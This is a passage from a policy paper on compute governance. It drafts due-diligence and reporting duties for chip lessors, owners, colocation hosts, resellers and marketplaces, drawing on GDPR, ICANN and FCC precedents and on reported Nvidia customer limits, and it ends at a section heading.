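Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the limit for customers that don't know in advance how much they will use. A customer that reached the limit without completing the checks would lose access. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that had violated the scheme.

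The proposal is less definite about resale. It would have the provider look into "sublessors" of the computing power "where relevant". A sublessor is a company that rents out what it has rented, so the provider, taking the wording literally, would examine the Tokyo reseller but not necessarily the developer behind it. Egan and Heim wanted to identify who was building the most capable models, so the inquiry needs to reach the developer. A legislator who borrows the proposal should specify that the inquiry covers the end customer and say when it is compulsory.

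Egan and Heim recommended substantial penalties for deliberate violations and suggested paying rewards to employees who report them. They drew on the history of American banking, where regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim also thought the government could carry out spot checks.

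Their argument that costs would be low is now outdated. They assumed that the affected providers would be few and rich, and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. GPU clouds have since become large suppliers, and many resellers lack the staff and money of those five companies.

Look-through duties have also gained official support since 2023, from the licence conditions that the Federal Register (2026) published in January and from the November export rule's limits on indirect access.

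The rule's main failure is that a company can control a machine without knowing who is using it. The Osaka operator still has to get the developer's name from the reseller. If the reseller lies, the operator may have no better information than before, and each extra reseller adds another company that could lie. A workable version of the rule needs a way for the operator to check the name independently.

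### All companies are jointly liable

Under joint and several liability, an authority or an injured party can recover the full amount from any one of the companies at fault, and that company can then try to recover shares from the rest. No company can therefore safely assume that another has done the due diligence. In Osaka, the authority wouldn't have to prove which of the four should have caught the developer, and it could still pursue the others if the reseller had vanished.

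The best theoretical support comes from company finance. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch 2010) studies the lawyers, investment banks and accountants who work on the same deal. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that one gatekeeper could prevent a fraud alone, but Tuch argued that several may be able to do so only together. The paper compares them with people whose separate wrongs cause a single injury, and proposes reforms to make them cooperate. A compute chain fits this description well. The reseller knows that the developer claims to be a small games studio, and the operator knows that someone is training on 1,000 chips, but these facts look suspicious only when combined.

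Nobody prominent seems to have proposed full joint liability for AI computing, probably for good reason. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered a group whose members share a result that depends on everyone's effort. If outsiders can observe only the result, and the members split all of the gain or loss, each gets only part of the benefit of working harder, so some will work less than would be best for the group.

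Suppose a $50,000 check would cut the expected fine for misuse by $120,000. A company that bore the whole fine would pay for the check. If three companies split the fine equally, the one that paid for the check would save only $40,000 and lose $10,000, so none of them would pay for it.

Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider so that the members' penalties can add up to more than the loss. A government could fill this role by charging each company the full fine. Each would then have enough reason to pay for the check, but would still prefer that another company did it first. The landlord would also face a ruinous fine over a developer it could not practically identify, and might refuse AI tenants altogether. Joint liability is easier to defend for companies that knowingly take part in a violation.

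### What a second check adds

The choice among these rules depends partly on whether repeated checks catch customers that earlier checks missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 customers use false identities and any one company's check catches 60% of them.

If three companies check independently, the first catches 600. The second catches 60% of the remaining 400, or 240, and the third catches 96 more. Together they catch 936, or 93.6%:

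1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.936

If the second and third companies accept the first one's certificate and sign without checking anything themselves, the total stays at 600, or 60%. The direct-customer rule also gives 60%, because only the last seller examines the end customer.

Real checks fall somewhere between these cases. If all three companies send the same passport scan to the same verification service, a forgery that passes once will probably pass all three times. A second company's check adds more if it uses a different source. For example, if the first company relied on documents, the second could phone the customer at a number listed in a public register.

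Repeated checks also wrongly reject more honest customers. If each check rejects 2% of them, three independent checks will reject about 5.9% at least once. The third check in this example finds fewer than half as many false identities as the second, at the same price. This favours two good checks by the companies closest to the use of the chips and none by the colocation host.

### Draft duties of a bare-metal lessor

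No single rule suits every duty, so the drafts that follow assign each duty to the company that can carry it out. A company's duties depend on what it does under a particular contract. A "lessor" here is any company that gives someone else control of whole servers, whatever it calls itself; in Osaka, the lessor is the operator.

1. **Identify the user.** Before handing over the servers, the lessor verifies its customer's identity and owners. If anyone else will control the operating system, the lessor verifies that person or company too, using at least one source of its own.
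2. **Check the AI licence.** If the rental is large enough to need a licence, the lessor confirms the holder, the permitted amount of computation and the dates with the authority that issued it.
3. **Record resale and changes of use.** The customer states whether it will resell and what the servers are for. It must update the lessor before a new user takes control or the purpose changes, and the lessor keeps dated records.
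4. **Report and stop.** If the licence is missing, expired or exceeded, the lessor tells the authority within a short fixed period and suspends the servers concerned, normally after giving the user time to save its work.

The first duty adapts the banking test for payable-through accounts. If the Tokyo reseller passes the server credentials to the developer, the operator must verify the developer. If the reseller keeps control and sells a managed service, the reseller counts as the user for this purpose, and the duties on resellers must cover its customers. The operator therefore doesn't need the reseller's whole customer list.

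A customer could still hand over its password without telling anyone. The lessor can't watch logins on an operating system it doesn't control, though it may notice traffic to unexpected places. The customer should bear the penalty for hiding a new user, and the lessor should be liable only if it ignored clear signs.

The lessor can check the licence against the upper limit on computation calculated from its bills. If a licence allows 10^26 operations and the holder rents 10,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations per second, the chips would need at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to use up the licence. A 90-day rental therefore can't exceed it. For a rental longer than 116 days, the lessor would have to ask how much of the time the chips will be working, or arrange a check before day 116.

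A customer could show the same licence to several lessors, and each would find it genuine. The authority therefore needs a running total of what all suppliers have provided under each licence, which no lessor can keep alone.

The third duty would give an investigator a history of the customer, not just the name recorded at signing. A bare-metal lessor often can't confirm a customer's stated purpose, but it can notice when a customer that asked for 50 servers to run a chatbot orders 500 more with the fast connections typical of training. Egan and Heim note that customers usually specify these details in their orders, so the lessor can ask about them without looking at code or data.

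### Whether a passive owner can carry a duty

The leasing company in Osaka has no engineers on site and may have no employees at all. It can't recognize a change of user, and it could take months to recover its chips. It would fail Kraakman's fourth condition for any duty to monitor.

However, before it signs a lease, it can decide who gets the chips and on what terms, and it can refuse an operator that won't identify itself. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how governments already use private contracts in this way. Regulators expect firms to reserve a right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design could give firms broad power without accountability.

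A duty can therefore rest on a passive owner if it consists of acts that an owner performs anyway, when it signs a lease, moves chips or sells them:

1. **Name an operator.** Before delivery, the owner tells the authority which company will run the chips, and that company accepts the lessor's duties in writing.
2. **Keep a list of the chips.** It records serial numbers and sites, and the lease obliges the operator to report any move.
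3. **Write the lease accordingly.** The owner can give the authority the operator's details, and can end the lease after an official finding of serious violation.
4. **Carry the duties if nobody else does.** If no operator has accepted them, the owner has the duties of a lessor itself.

The fourth clause covers the financing vehicle that leases chips directly to a developer's own engineers, an arrangement that a law about cloud companies would miss. The vehicle would have to check the developer's identity and licence or pay an agent to do it. The developer couldn't take the operator's place and run the check on itself.

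The draft leaves out lenders and shareholders, who only provide money, unless they come to own the chips. Some owners will object that they also only provide money, but the draft covers them because they own the chips. A lender could become an owner by seizing the chips after a default, which is a realistic possibility when companies such as CoreWeave borrow against their equipment. The lender would then need a short grace period, perhaps 30 days, to name a new operator.

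Finding legal authority for these duties could be harder than drafting them. Egan and Heim thought that extending their scheme to companies that supply computing hardware would probably require new authority beyond the 2021 executive order on cloud services. The November export rule also doesn't require an owner to name an operator.

### Draft duties of a colocation host

The case for giving a host any duty is weakest in a chain like the one in Osaka, where other companies are better placed to carry it out. It is much stronger when a developer buys chips and installs them in rented space. That arrangement has no lessor, reseller or separate owner, so the host may be the only outside company in regular contact with the installation.

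1. **Identify the tenant.** Before switching on the power, the host verifies the tenant's legal name, address and main owners, and asks whether the tenant will use the machines itself or serve others.
2. **Record who owns the machines.** The tenant declares the owner of the AI servers in each hall and reports changes. The host compares this with any delivery papers it handles, but doesn't have to open a server.
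3. **Report large new loads.** The host tells the authority when a tenant contracts for more than a set amount of power for AI computing, or exceeds that amount without a new contract.
4. **Cut power on official order.** The host disconnects the circuits named in a written order from the authority.

The authority could check hosts' reports against two lists it would already have, one of chips reported by their owners and one of operators that had accepted duties. If a host reported 50 megawatts of AI servers at a site on neither list, the authority would know that a company was missing and where to look for it. The host wouldn't have to work out what the machines compute.

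The power level would need to be set carefully. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the roughly 760 chips at the limit of the November rule would draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a fixed number of megawatts would let through more computing power with each generation.

The fourth duty should be the last step in a sequence. The authority would first order the company that can stop a single job or server to do so. If that company refused or couldn't be found, the host would disconnect the network cables, which stops remote use but leaves the machines on. The host would cut the power only if the work continued. In an emergency the authority could skip a step, but it would have to state the reason in its order.

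### Hosts' likely objections

Hosts would probably raise privacy first. Tenants choose colocation partly because the host doesn't pry into their business, and some don't want rivals to learn where their machines are. But the draft gives the host no right to look at data, and hosts already keep visitors' names and customers' payment details. Reports would go to the authority, not to other companies. Heim and Egan suggested this one-way arrangement for cloud companies' usage figures, partly because sharing them with competitors could raise antitrust problems.

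That reply doesn't remove the risk completely. A government list of every large AI installation, with its address and owner, would be valuable to spies and thieves. The authority should collect no more than it needs and protect the list at least as well as the companies protect their sites.

Hosts could also object that they can't afford to become investigators. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and hosts earn far less per megawatt than GPU clouds do. The draft keeps costs down by relying on leases, deliveries and billing and requiring no new meters. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the work costs $20,000 per AI tenant per year. A host with ten such tenants and Core Scientific's $635 million in annual billing would spend about 0.03% of that income. A small host with one tenant and $2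 million a year would spend 1%, which is enough to justify a simple form and an exemption for small sites.

The number of hosts is also manageable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, a size they considered sufficient for a large training run. Only a minority of those housed AI chips in 2023. The total has certainly grown since, but it is still small compared with the number of customers a bank has.

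The most serious objection concerns harm to other tenants. A hall may serve dozens of companies that have done nothing wrong and can't easily move their work elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) advises customers and providers to consider how hard facilities and equipment are to replace when they agree on termination rights. The firm also recommends that the contract state who bears each risk. Leases and cloud contracts could apply this advice to official shutdowns by requiring separate circuits for large customers and advance warning where possible.

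Contracts can't fully protect a colocation host from claims by the operator's customers, because the host has no contract with them. A host that follows a valid order should have the same protection from lawsuits as a US bank that closes an account after official notice. That protection would leave an innocent customer to bear the loss of a stopped training run. If the authority named the wrong circuit or acted on bad information, the government should pay for that loss. This would also give officials a reason to try the narrower steps first.

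## Binding resellers, marketplaces and small GPU clouds

Under the draft duties for lessors, the operator in Osaka doesn't have to identify the developer if the Tokyo reseller keeps control of the servers and sells a managed service. The reseller then has to do it, because only the reseller deals with the developer, though it may have the least reason of any company in the chain to do it well.

Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips, rented for about $7.19 an hour in late November 2026 (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). At that price, renting 1,000 of them for 30 days costs about $5.2 million. A reseller that keeps 5% earns about $260,000, and it loses all of that if it asks a question the customer won't answer. If a regulator catches one bad sale in ten, the fine for a sale of this size would have to exceed $2.6 million to outweigh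 the profit. A small reseller couldn't pay that much, a new one has no reputation to protect, and one abroad may be beyond the regulator's reach.

Other industries also sell or deliver services through intermediaries that the regulator can't easily supervise. EU data-protection law makes the first contractor responsible for its subcontractors, and the domain-name system makes accredited companies responsible for their resellers. US telephone rules cut off companies that won't register or help trace a call.

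### Subcontractors in EU data-protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If a hospital keeps patient records with a software company that stores them on a rented cloud, the hospital is the controller, the software company is the processor, and the cloud provider is a sub-processor.

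Article 28 requires the hospital's written permission before the software company brings in the cloud. The permission can name one subcontractor or cover subcontractors in general. If it is general, the software company must tell the hospital about each new subcontractor and give it a chance to object. The law also requires a flow-down clause: the software company's contract with the cloud must impose the same data-protection duties as the hospital's own contract, including the duty to allow audits. If the cloud fails in its duties, the software company "shall remain fully liable" to the hospital.

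The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in October 2024 that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor in the chain readily available, but doesn't have to collect every sub-processing contract.

There is little evidence that the chain of contracts works. Twenty-two European authorities examined how about 100 public bodies used cloud services in 2022. In their joint report, they found that many had trouble negotiating terms with large cloud companies and had little control over sub-processors. Full liability may also offer less protection than it seems to, because commercial contracts often cap the damages one party can recover from the other.

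A more basic difference is who has a reason to enforce the contracts. The hospital is at the start of the chain and has its own reason, because it wants its records protected. In a compute chain, the company that needs checking is at the far end, and neither it nor its reseller gains from the check. Compute law can therefore borrow contract wording from Article 28, but the article is little help in predicting who will enforce it.

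### Domain-name registrars and their resellers

ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, accredits companies called registrars to register names such as example.com. Many registrars sell through resellers, often web-hosting firms, that have no contract with ICANN. This structure resembles a compute chain, with an accredited company, an intermediary the accrediting body doesn't supervise, and a customer who may intend harm.

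ICANN's 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement makes the registrar responsible for every name it registers, whoever made the sale. The registrar must have a written agreement with each reseller that lets the registrar meet its own duties. If the registrar learns that a reseller is putting it in breach, it must take reasonable steps to enforce the reseller agreement. The definition of a reseller includes companies that sell with the registrar's actual knowledge but without a formal arrangement, so a registrar can't avoid responsibility by leaving the relationship unwritten.

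Two other provisions deserve copying. The customer must accept a registration agreement with the registrar itself, even when buying from a reseller, so the registrar has a contract it can enforce against someone it has never dealt with. A customer who registers a name and lets somebody else use it must also accept liability for the harm the user causes, unless the customer discloses the user's identity within seven days to anyone with reasonable evidence of the harm. Under a similar rule, a compute reseller would be liable for harm its customer caused unless it could name that customer.

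The agreement has produced some measurable enforcement. Since April 2024 it has also required registrars to act against names used for phishing, malware and similar abuse. ICANN reported that its investigations led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names in the first six months. That is a small share of the more than 200 million names under ICANN's contracts, and the figure doesn't show how many of the suspended names came through resellers. The accuracy of customers' details is harder to judge because ICANN suspended its regular tests in 2018, after EU privacy law led registrars to hide most contact details from the public.

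### Telephone companies and traceback

An illegal robocall, an automated call that may carry a scam, often passes through several telephone companies before it reaches a phone. Each company knows which one handed it the call, but may know nothing about the caller. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, has based its robocall rules on the limited information each company has.

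A company that carries calls must file in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where it certifies what it does to prevent illegal calls and names a contact. Other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed. Each company must also know its customers and take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending it calls aren't passing on large amounts of illegal traffic.

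When investigators want to find the source of a call, they use traceback:

1. An industry group that the FCC has designated asks the company that delivered the call who sent it.
2. That company names the previous company in the chain.
3. The group asks the previous company the same question and continues until it reaches the caller or a company that won't answer.

A company that won't answer has broken the rules, and the FCC can remove it from the database. No company has to keep a list of the other companies' customers. The time limit applies to each company separately, so a call that passed through four of them could take four days to trace, or longer over a weekend.

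The time limits under the three sets of rules differ widely:

| Rules | Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A processor discovers a data breach | It tells the controller "without undue delay"; the controller normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| GDPR | A processor with general permission plans to add a subcontractor | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| ICANN | A customer registers a name | 15 days to verify an email address or telephone number; otherwise the registrar checks by hand or suspends the name |
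| ICANN | Law enforcement sends a well-founded report of illegal activity | 24 hours for a person with power to act to review it |
| ICANN | ICANN notifies a registrar of a breach | 21 days to correct it |
| FCC | A company receives a traceback request | 24 hours, with the clock starting in business hours |
| FCC | The FCC removes a company from the database | Two business days for others to stop accepting its calls |

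The best result came from a campaign against one group that sold fake car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC told telephone companies to stop carrying the group's calls, and it later reported that car warranty scam calls had fallen by 99%. The overall effect is less clear. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated a little over 50 billion robocalls in each of those years. YouMail's count includes legal calls, such as appointment reminders, so both figures can be right.

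The database also shows how a register can become unreliable. The FCC accepted most filings without checking them, and some companies uploaded blank or irrelevant documents. In December 2024 it ordered more than 2,400 companies to correct their filings or explain themselves, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200. Before the removals, a listing was weak evidence that a company did anything to prevent illegal calls, yet every company that accepted its traffic was entitled to treat it as registered.

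ICANN's agreement is the best starting point for computing power because it gives the supplier a contract with the end customer. Traceback would help where a chain has several resellers, since even a four-day trace would usually finish before a large training run ended.

### A draft resale contract

In the terms below, the supplier is whichever company sells computing power to the reseller, whether or not it owns the chips.

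1. Consent. The reseller may resell only with the supplier's written consent, which states whether its customers will control servers directly or use a managed service.
2. Flow-down. The reseller puts the same duties into every customer contract, including the duties to tell the truth about identity and purpose, to hold any AI licence the law requires, and to report changes.
3. Records. Before a customer's first job, the reseller records its legal name, address, main owners, ultimate parent, stated purpose and licence number. It gives the customer a permanent identifier that appears in the supplier's usage records, and keeps the file for two years after the last use.
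4. Audit. An independent auditor examines a random sample of customer files once a year, and any relevant file after a serious incident.
5. Further resale. The reseller's customers may resell only if the supplier agrees and the new reseller accepts these terms. The chain may not contain more than two resellers.
6. Notice. The reseller answers an official request for a customer's identity within 24 hours. It reports a change in a large customer's ownership or purpose within five business days, and tells the supplier at once if it discovers false information.
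7. Suspension and termination. The supplier may suspend one customer immediately if a required licence is missing or an authority orders it. The reseller has ten days to correct faulty records. If it fails, or loses its registration, the supplier stops new sales within two business days and gives innocent customers time to move.

The end customer would also accept a one-page agreement with the operator of the machines, as domain-name buyers do with a registrar. The agreement would let the operator suspend a customer that lied without first resolving a dispute with the reseller over what their contract allowed.

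Resellers' main commercial objection is that a supplier could use their customer lists to take their business. The identifier in the third clause answers this objection. For managed services, the supplier would see that customer 17 had used 400 chips for three weeks, but not the customer's name. The authority could get the name from the reseller within a day. Where the customer controls the servers directly, the supplier also needs the name, as the draft duties for lessors require. A dishonest reseller could still give one customer several identifiers, so auditors would have to check for this by comparing payments, addresses and owners.

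The number of files an auditor reads in each audit matters more than the frequency of audits. Suppose 5% of a reseller's files are false and the auditor can recognize a false one. A random sample of 30 files will include at least one false file about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30), and a sample of 60 will do so about 95% of the time. For a reseller with only 40 customers, reading every file would be simpler.

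Limiting the chain to two resellers will exclude some legitimate business. A software company might buy capacity from a national distributor that buys from a regional one, then sell it to its own clients. But each extra reseller takes a cut of the price and adds a day to a trace, and the companies can usually shorten the chain by having one reseller act as another's sales agent. An agent finds the customer without becoming a separate seller, so it doesn't count as another reseller in the chain.

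The law would have to require these terms, because suppliers often can't obtain them by bargaining. When CoreWeave depended on Microsoft for most of its revenue, it could not insist on auditing Microsoft's customer files. Small suppliers would face the same problem with any reseller that buys most of their capacity. And if a reseller broke the terms, the supplier could normally only claim damages or end the contract. The law should therefore let the authority enforce the record-keeping and notice terms directly against the reseller.

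The supplier's own liability is harder to settle. A workable compromise would make a supplier fully liable for failures by unregistered resellers. For registered resellers, it would be liable only if it left out a required contract term, skipped the audit or ignored a warning. Suppliers would then have a good reason to prefer registered resellers, which would encourage resellers to register. If the law instead copied Article 28 and held suppliers fully liable for every reseller's failure, many suppliers would stop selling to resellers. If suppliers had no liability, they would sign the contract and then ignore it.

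### When a supplier can rely on a reseller's check

Hardly any compute reseller has the kind of supervision that US banking's reliance rule requires, so a new law has to create it or find a substitute. Reliance on a reseller's identity check seems reasonable if all of these are true:

- The reseller is on an official register, and an authority can inspect its records.
- The supplier can obtain the documents behind a check within a day.
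- The reseller made the check itself and did not accept it from another reseller.
- The reseller and the customer have no common owner.
- The last audit found no serious failures.

The fourth condition covers a developer that sets up its own reseller. The supplier would have to compare the two companies' ownership records, which is easy when both companies appear in public registers and difficult when one has owners in a country that keeps no such register. The supplier should then itself check the customer if the comparison is difficult.

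Reliance on another firm's checks should cover only the customer's identity and ownership. As in banking, it can't replace monitoring. It also shouldn't cover the AI licence, which the supplier can confirm with the issuing authority for almost nothing. The lessor still needs to do its own check when the customer will control the operating system.

A supplier also shouldn't keep relying on a check when the facts no longer fit it. If a reseller describes a customer as a university department and the customer orders 2,000 chips for three months, the supplier has to ask about the order, even if the earlier check raised no concerns.

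### Resellers in other countries

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American suppliers supervise their foreign resellers. The telephone rules suggest a better way to use the same leverage. Foreign telephone companies that send calls showing US numbers directly into the United States must also be in the FCC's database, or American companies may not accept those calls. The FCC can order every American company to stop taking a foreign company's calls, so it doesn't have to fine that company.

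A compute law could likewise forbid suppliers from selling large amounts of computing power to unregistered resellers. To register, a foreign reseller would have to agree to answer identity requests within 24 hours, accept that its suppliers must cut it off if it doesn't, and name an agent in the supplier's country who can accept legal papers. The GDPR similarly requires most non-EU companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU to appoint a representative there.

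Regulators could require resellers with few assets to leave a deposit with their supplier. A deposit of one month's expected profit, about $260,000 in the earlier example, would give a reseller something to lose even if no court can reach it. The deposit alone wouldn't deter a reseller that expected to escape detection nine times out of ten, but together with the loss of supply it would make starting again under a new name more expensive. Deposits would also tie up money that small honest resellers need, so regulators should require them only for large orders from companies without a track record.

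Local law may prevent the reseller from keeping its promise. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an EU country will recognize a foreign authority's demand for personal data only if an international agreement supports it, although the company may have other legal grounds for the transfer. A French reseller that received an American request for its customer's passport might have to either break its contract or risk a fine at home. Company names and addresses cause less trouble. For other information, the reseller could answer its own national authority, which would pass on the facts under an agreement between governments that an international AI licence would need anyway.

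This approach works only while foreign resellers need chips or capacity from companies subject to the law. It would not bind a reseller that buys from a supplier in a country that hasn't adopted the rule.

### Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business

A small GPU cloud that owns its chips doesn't get its computing power from a supplier that could impose these terms. Nvidia often has the most influence over such a cloud, because it can refuse to sell the cloud more chips. Several news reports from 2026 describe Nvidia using that influence, though most rely on unnamed sources and Nvidia has confirmed little.

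Nvidia's first step was a list of approved buyers. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a July Financial Times report that Nvidia tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over several months, and that more than half of its previous customers there lost their clearance to buy. They could apply again after making changes. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* adds that GPU clouds in particular had failed the review. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

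In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that the newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. The limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams had passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit when the news agency AFP asked about it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the limit as global.

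The limit resembles a flow-down rule in that Nvidia used a sale to control what its customer could sell to others. But the reports don't say that cloud companies had to impose the limit on their own resellers. A cloud company could perhaps count a Singaporean reseller as a non-Chinese customer, even if all of that reseller's customers were in Beijing. A written clause would normally settle this, define a Chinese company and specify how to measure a company's share of the business.

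A percentage is also a strange safety limit. A cloud with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply, while one with 100 chips would break the rule by renting them 60. The November export rule limits the amount of computing power instead, so the large cloud would need a government licence and the small one would not. The percentage would do more to reduce Nvidia's dependence on clouds that mainly serve Chinese companies than to keep large amounts of computing power from any one developer.

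The teams that sell the chips were also responsible for enforcement, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. Sales staff know their customers well, but they usually have a reason to keep selling to good ones.

The restrictions became stricter as they passed down the chain. Around the time BIS published its rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). On 26 November, CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply GPU clouds that would rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that CNBC cited two people, and treats the limit of about 50%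 as Nvidia's own stated position. The export rule applies only above its size limit and doesn't require sellers to go this far.

Nvidia has since moved closer to a look-through duty, if a report in The Information is right. GPU clouds must now reportedly tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips, and Nvidia can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Faisal, who relays the report, adds that Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements.

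Private rules like these can take effect in days, and they reach companies abroad that no American regulator could inspect. But they are a weak substitute for law, because a cloud that loses its supply has no written standard to meet and nobody independent to appeal to. Nvidia also has its own interests in the outcome, because it owns shares in some GPU clouds and supports others financially. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares it to a central bank for these companies. If clouds give Nvidia their customer lists to help it comply with export law, Nvidia could also use the lists to decide which of those customers to approach directly. A legislator who wants chipmakers to collect such lists should specify what chipmakers may use them for, or have the clouds send the lists to the authority instead.

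### Marketplaces

A compute marketplace matches people who need chips with people who have some to spare. On Vast.ai, for example, the owner of a single machine can list it beside those of commercial data centers. The owner sets a price and the renter pays through the website. Such a marketplace might have thousands of owners, many with fewer than ten chips, and expecting each of them to check renters' passports and search company registers would be unrealistic.

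The marketplace can do the due diligence once on behalf of all the chip owners. It already opens the renter's account and takes the payment. It may also be the only company that can add up what a renter uses. If a developer rents eight chips from each of 100 owners, each owner sees only eight, but the marketplace's records show all 800.

Existing marketplace law mostly requires checks on sellers. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, makes online marketplaces collect and verify the identity, tax number and bank details of high-volume sellers, mainly to deter the sale of stolen and counterfeit goods. With computing power, the renters are the greater concern, so marketplaces would have to apply much the same checks to them.

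A marketplace should count as a reseller if it takes the renter's money or issues the login, even if its terms of service describe it as a mere introducer. It would then have a reseller's duties to identify the renter, keep records and answer official requests. If it only publishes advertisements and the parties make their own contract, the owner of the machines is the lessor and has a lessor's duties. The same would apply to an owner who meets a renter on a marketplace and then deals with them privately to avoid the fee.

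Owners would keep two small tasks, accepting only renters with an identifier from the marketplace and disconnecting a renter when the marketplace told them to. An owner who listed a whole cluster would have to register as a lessor, because a cluster in one place can support work that scattered machines can't.

The scattered machines probably pose less risk than one might expect from their number. Ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center, which makes it hard to train a large model across many homes and offices. A developer with a valuable model would also hesitate to put it on a stranger's machine, since the owner could try to copy it. A marketplace is well suited to running many copies of a small trained model, because that work is much easier to divide among machines.

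Some marketplaces have no central company to hold responsible. On the Akash Network, GPU owners bid for jobs through a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain, and renters can pay in cryptocurrency. A law could treat the company that runs the main website or converts the payments as the marketplace. If a renter uses neither service, the duty would fall on the GPU owner. Small owners would often ignore it, so a regulator would do better to look for the few owners with large clusters.

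### Relief for small firms

Suppose a reseller has 40 customers and earns $50,000 a year after paying its supplier. If a full check costs $500, checking all 40 costs $20,000, or 40% of that income. If the law requires full checks only for the three customers with large orders, and a $20 check for the other 37, the total falls to $2,240, or about 4.5%. These figures are illustrative, but simplified checks for small orders would probably help far more than a modest subsidy.

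The simple check could consist of a verified email address, a payment card or bank account in the customer's name, and a search of sanctions lists. If the order grew beyond the set size, the reseller would start the full check before supplying the additional capacity.

Exempting small resellers altogether would be a mistake, because a developer could then seek one out. The FCC made a similar mistake when it gave telephone companies with 100,000 lines or fewer extra time to adopt caller ID authentication. It later found that some of them, mainly companies without networks of their own, were originating a large and growing number of illegal robocalls, and it shortened their extension by a year. Companies without their own networks were the telephone industry's closest equivalent to compute resellers without machines. Relief should therefore depend on the size of the customer's order, and every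 reseller above a trivial size should at least have to register and answer official requests.

The GDPR illustrates the opposite error, an exemption that helps almost nobody. Article 30, as adopted in 2016, exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they handle personal data more than occasionally, as nearly every company with a payroll or a customer list does.

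A shared register would reduce the cost of the checks that remain. Resellers would register once with the authority, and every supplier could look them up instead of sending its own questionnaire. To identify customers, a law could build on the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks already use to identify companies in financial trades. Each code's public record gives the company's legal name and address and, where the company has reported them, its direct and ultimate parents. The parent data would help suppliers apply the export rule, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company can get a code for a modest annual fee.

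The FCC's experience suggests that the authority should check applications before listing anyone and test some listings afterwards. The FCC has also added an annual recertification and a $100 filing fee, which a real company can easily pay. A register of compute resellers should record when the authority last inspected each company, so that suppliers can tell an inspected reseller from one that has only filled in a form. It should omit customers' names, since traceback gives investigators most of what they need without a central file.

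Even with cheaper checks, large suppliers may decide that resellers aren't worth the trouble. This can happen quickly. In November 2026, within about ten days of the export rule taking effect, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Lenders held back about $500 million from Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had planned to serve the Chinese company ByteDance. *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which an executive at another cloud provider complained that "no one knows how to apply for this licence". The rule was meant to cause some of these refusals, but the halt in shipments also affects local cloud companies that have no Chinese customers.

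Young GPU clouds would struggle to survive such a pause. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* points out that many have borrowed heavily, and they owe interest whether or not the chips arrive. If enough of them fail, their customers will move to the largest clouds. That would make due diligence easier, because there would be fewer companies to watch, but it would leave smaller developers with fewer sellers and probably higher prices.

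A legislator can reduce this risk by assuring suppliers in advance that they won't be penalized for a registered reseller's well-hidden lie if they have followed the contract, checked the register and acted on warnings. Before cutting off a reseller for compliance reasons, a supplier should have to give those reasons in writing and allow ten days for a correction, except where the law requires immediate action. The authority should also publish its forms and guidance before the duty begins. Suppliers could still drop unprofitable customers, and some will leave the resale business anyway. Small resellers could then pool their orders through a larger registered one, which would keep them in business but add a company to the chain.

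## Setting size thresholds when capacity is split across providers

Sellers of computing power need to know when an order is large enough to require a full check, a report or an AI licence. The US export rule of November 2026 sets the limit at 12,000,000 TPP. A seller has to convert that figure into chips, and a colocation host, which sees little besides electricity use, has to convert it again into kilowatts. Neither conversion helps much if the customer has split its order among providers and nobody knows the total.

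### From TPP to chips

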